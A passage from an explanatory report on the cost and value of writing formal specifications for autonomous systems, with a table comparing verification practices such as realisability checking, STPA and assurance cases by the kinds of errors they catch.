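Rozier calls specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in checking autonomous systems. In one study of an automated air traffic control system, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the model checker ran for less than 10 hours. A follow-up study compared many possible designs. Preparing its inputs took over 1,000 person-hours, while the 1,620 checks took about 135 hours in total, an average of five minutes each. Including the inputs for all the other analyses, preparation took more than 2,000 person-hours, about a year's work for one person.

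These figures include the time spent on models of the system as well as on the formulas, so the formulas alone took less time. They also compare people's time with computer time, which is far cheaper. Even so, a faster model checker would save little time if writing its inputs still took people most of the total.

Writing a specification may still be worth the effort. Rozier cites estimates that 70% of faults enter a project in the early design phases, that developers find only 3.5% during those phases, and that removing a fault at final acceptance or in operation costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it early. If an early repair takes one hour, preventing a single late one would justify 100 hours of writing. But these estimates cover all faults and do not show how many a written specification would have prevented.

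The other practices have drawbacks too, though nobody has measured them as clearly. Chen and colleagues resorted to spreadsheets to manage their 150 or more subcases and plan to automate the diagrams. In the German research project where Schubert and colleagues developed their process, engineers often did not know what information their colleagues needed to define an indicator. A small drone company is unlikely to have the resources for every practice, so it has to choose according to the errors that worry it most.

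In the table, "yes" means a practice is well suited to finding that kind of error, and "sometimes" means success depends on somebody asking the right question or measuring the right quantity.

| Practice | Wrong formula | Missing case | Conflict | False assumption | Assumption too strong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving assertions | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | No | No | Six errors in DLR's monitors |
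| Conditions against empty proofs | No | No | No | No | Yes | Two faulty braking models built as examples |
| Realisability checking | No | No | Yes | No | No | Conflicts in flight-control and robot requirements |
| Assurance case with defeaters | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | No errors reported by Chen and colleagues |
| STPA | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | No count from Chen and colleagues or Schubert and colleagues |
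| Simulation with mixed risk factors | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Autopilot limits that failed only in wind |
| Monitoring assumptions in operation | No | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes | Demonstrated in drone flights |
| Safety performance indicators | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Waymo's school-bus fault, after deployment |
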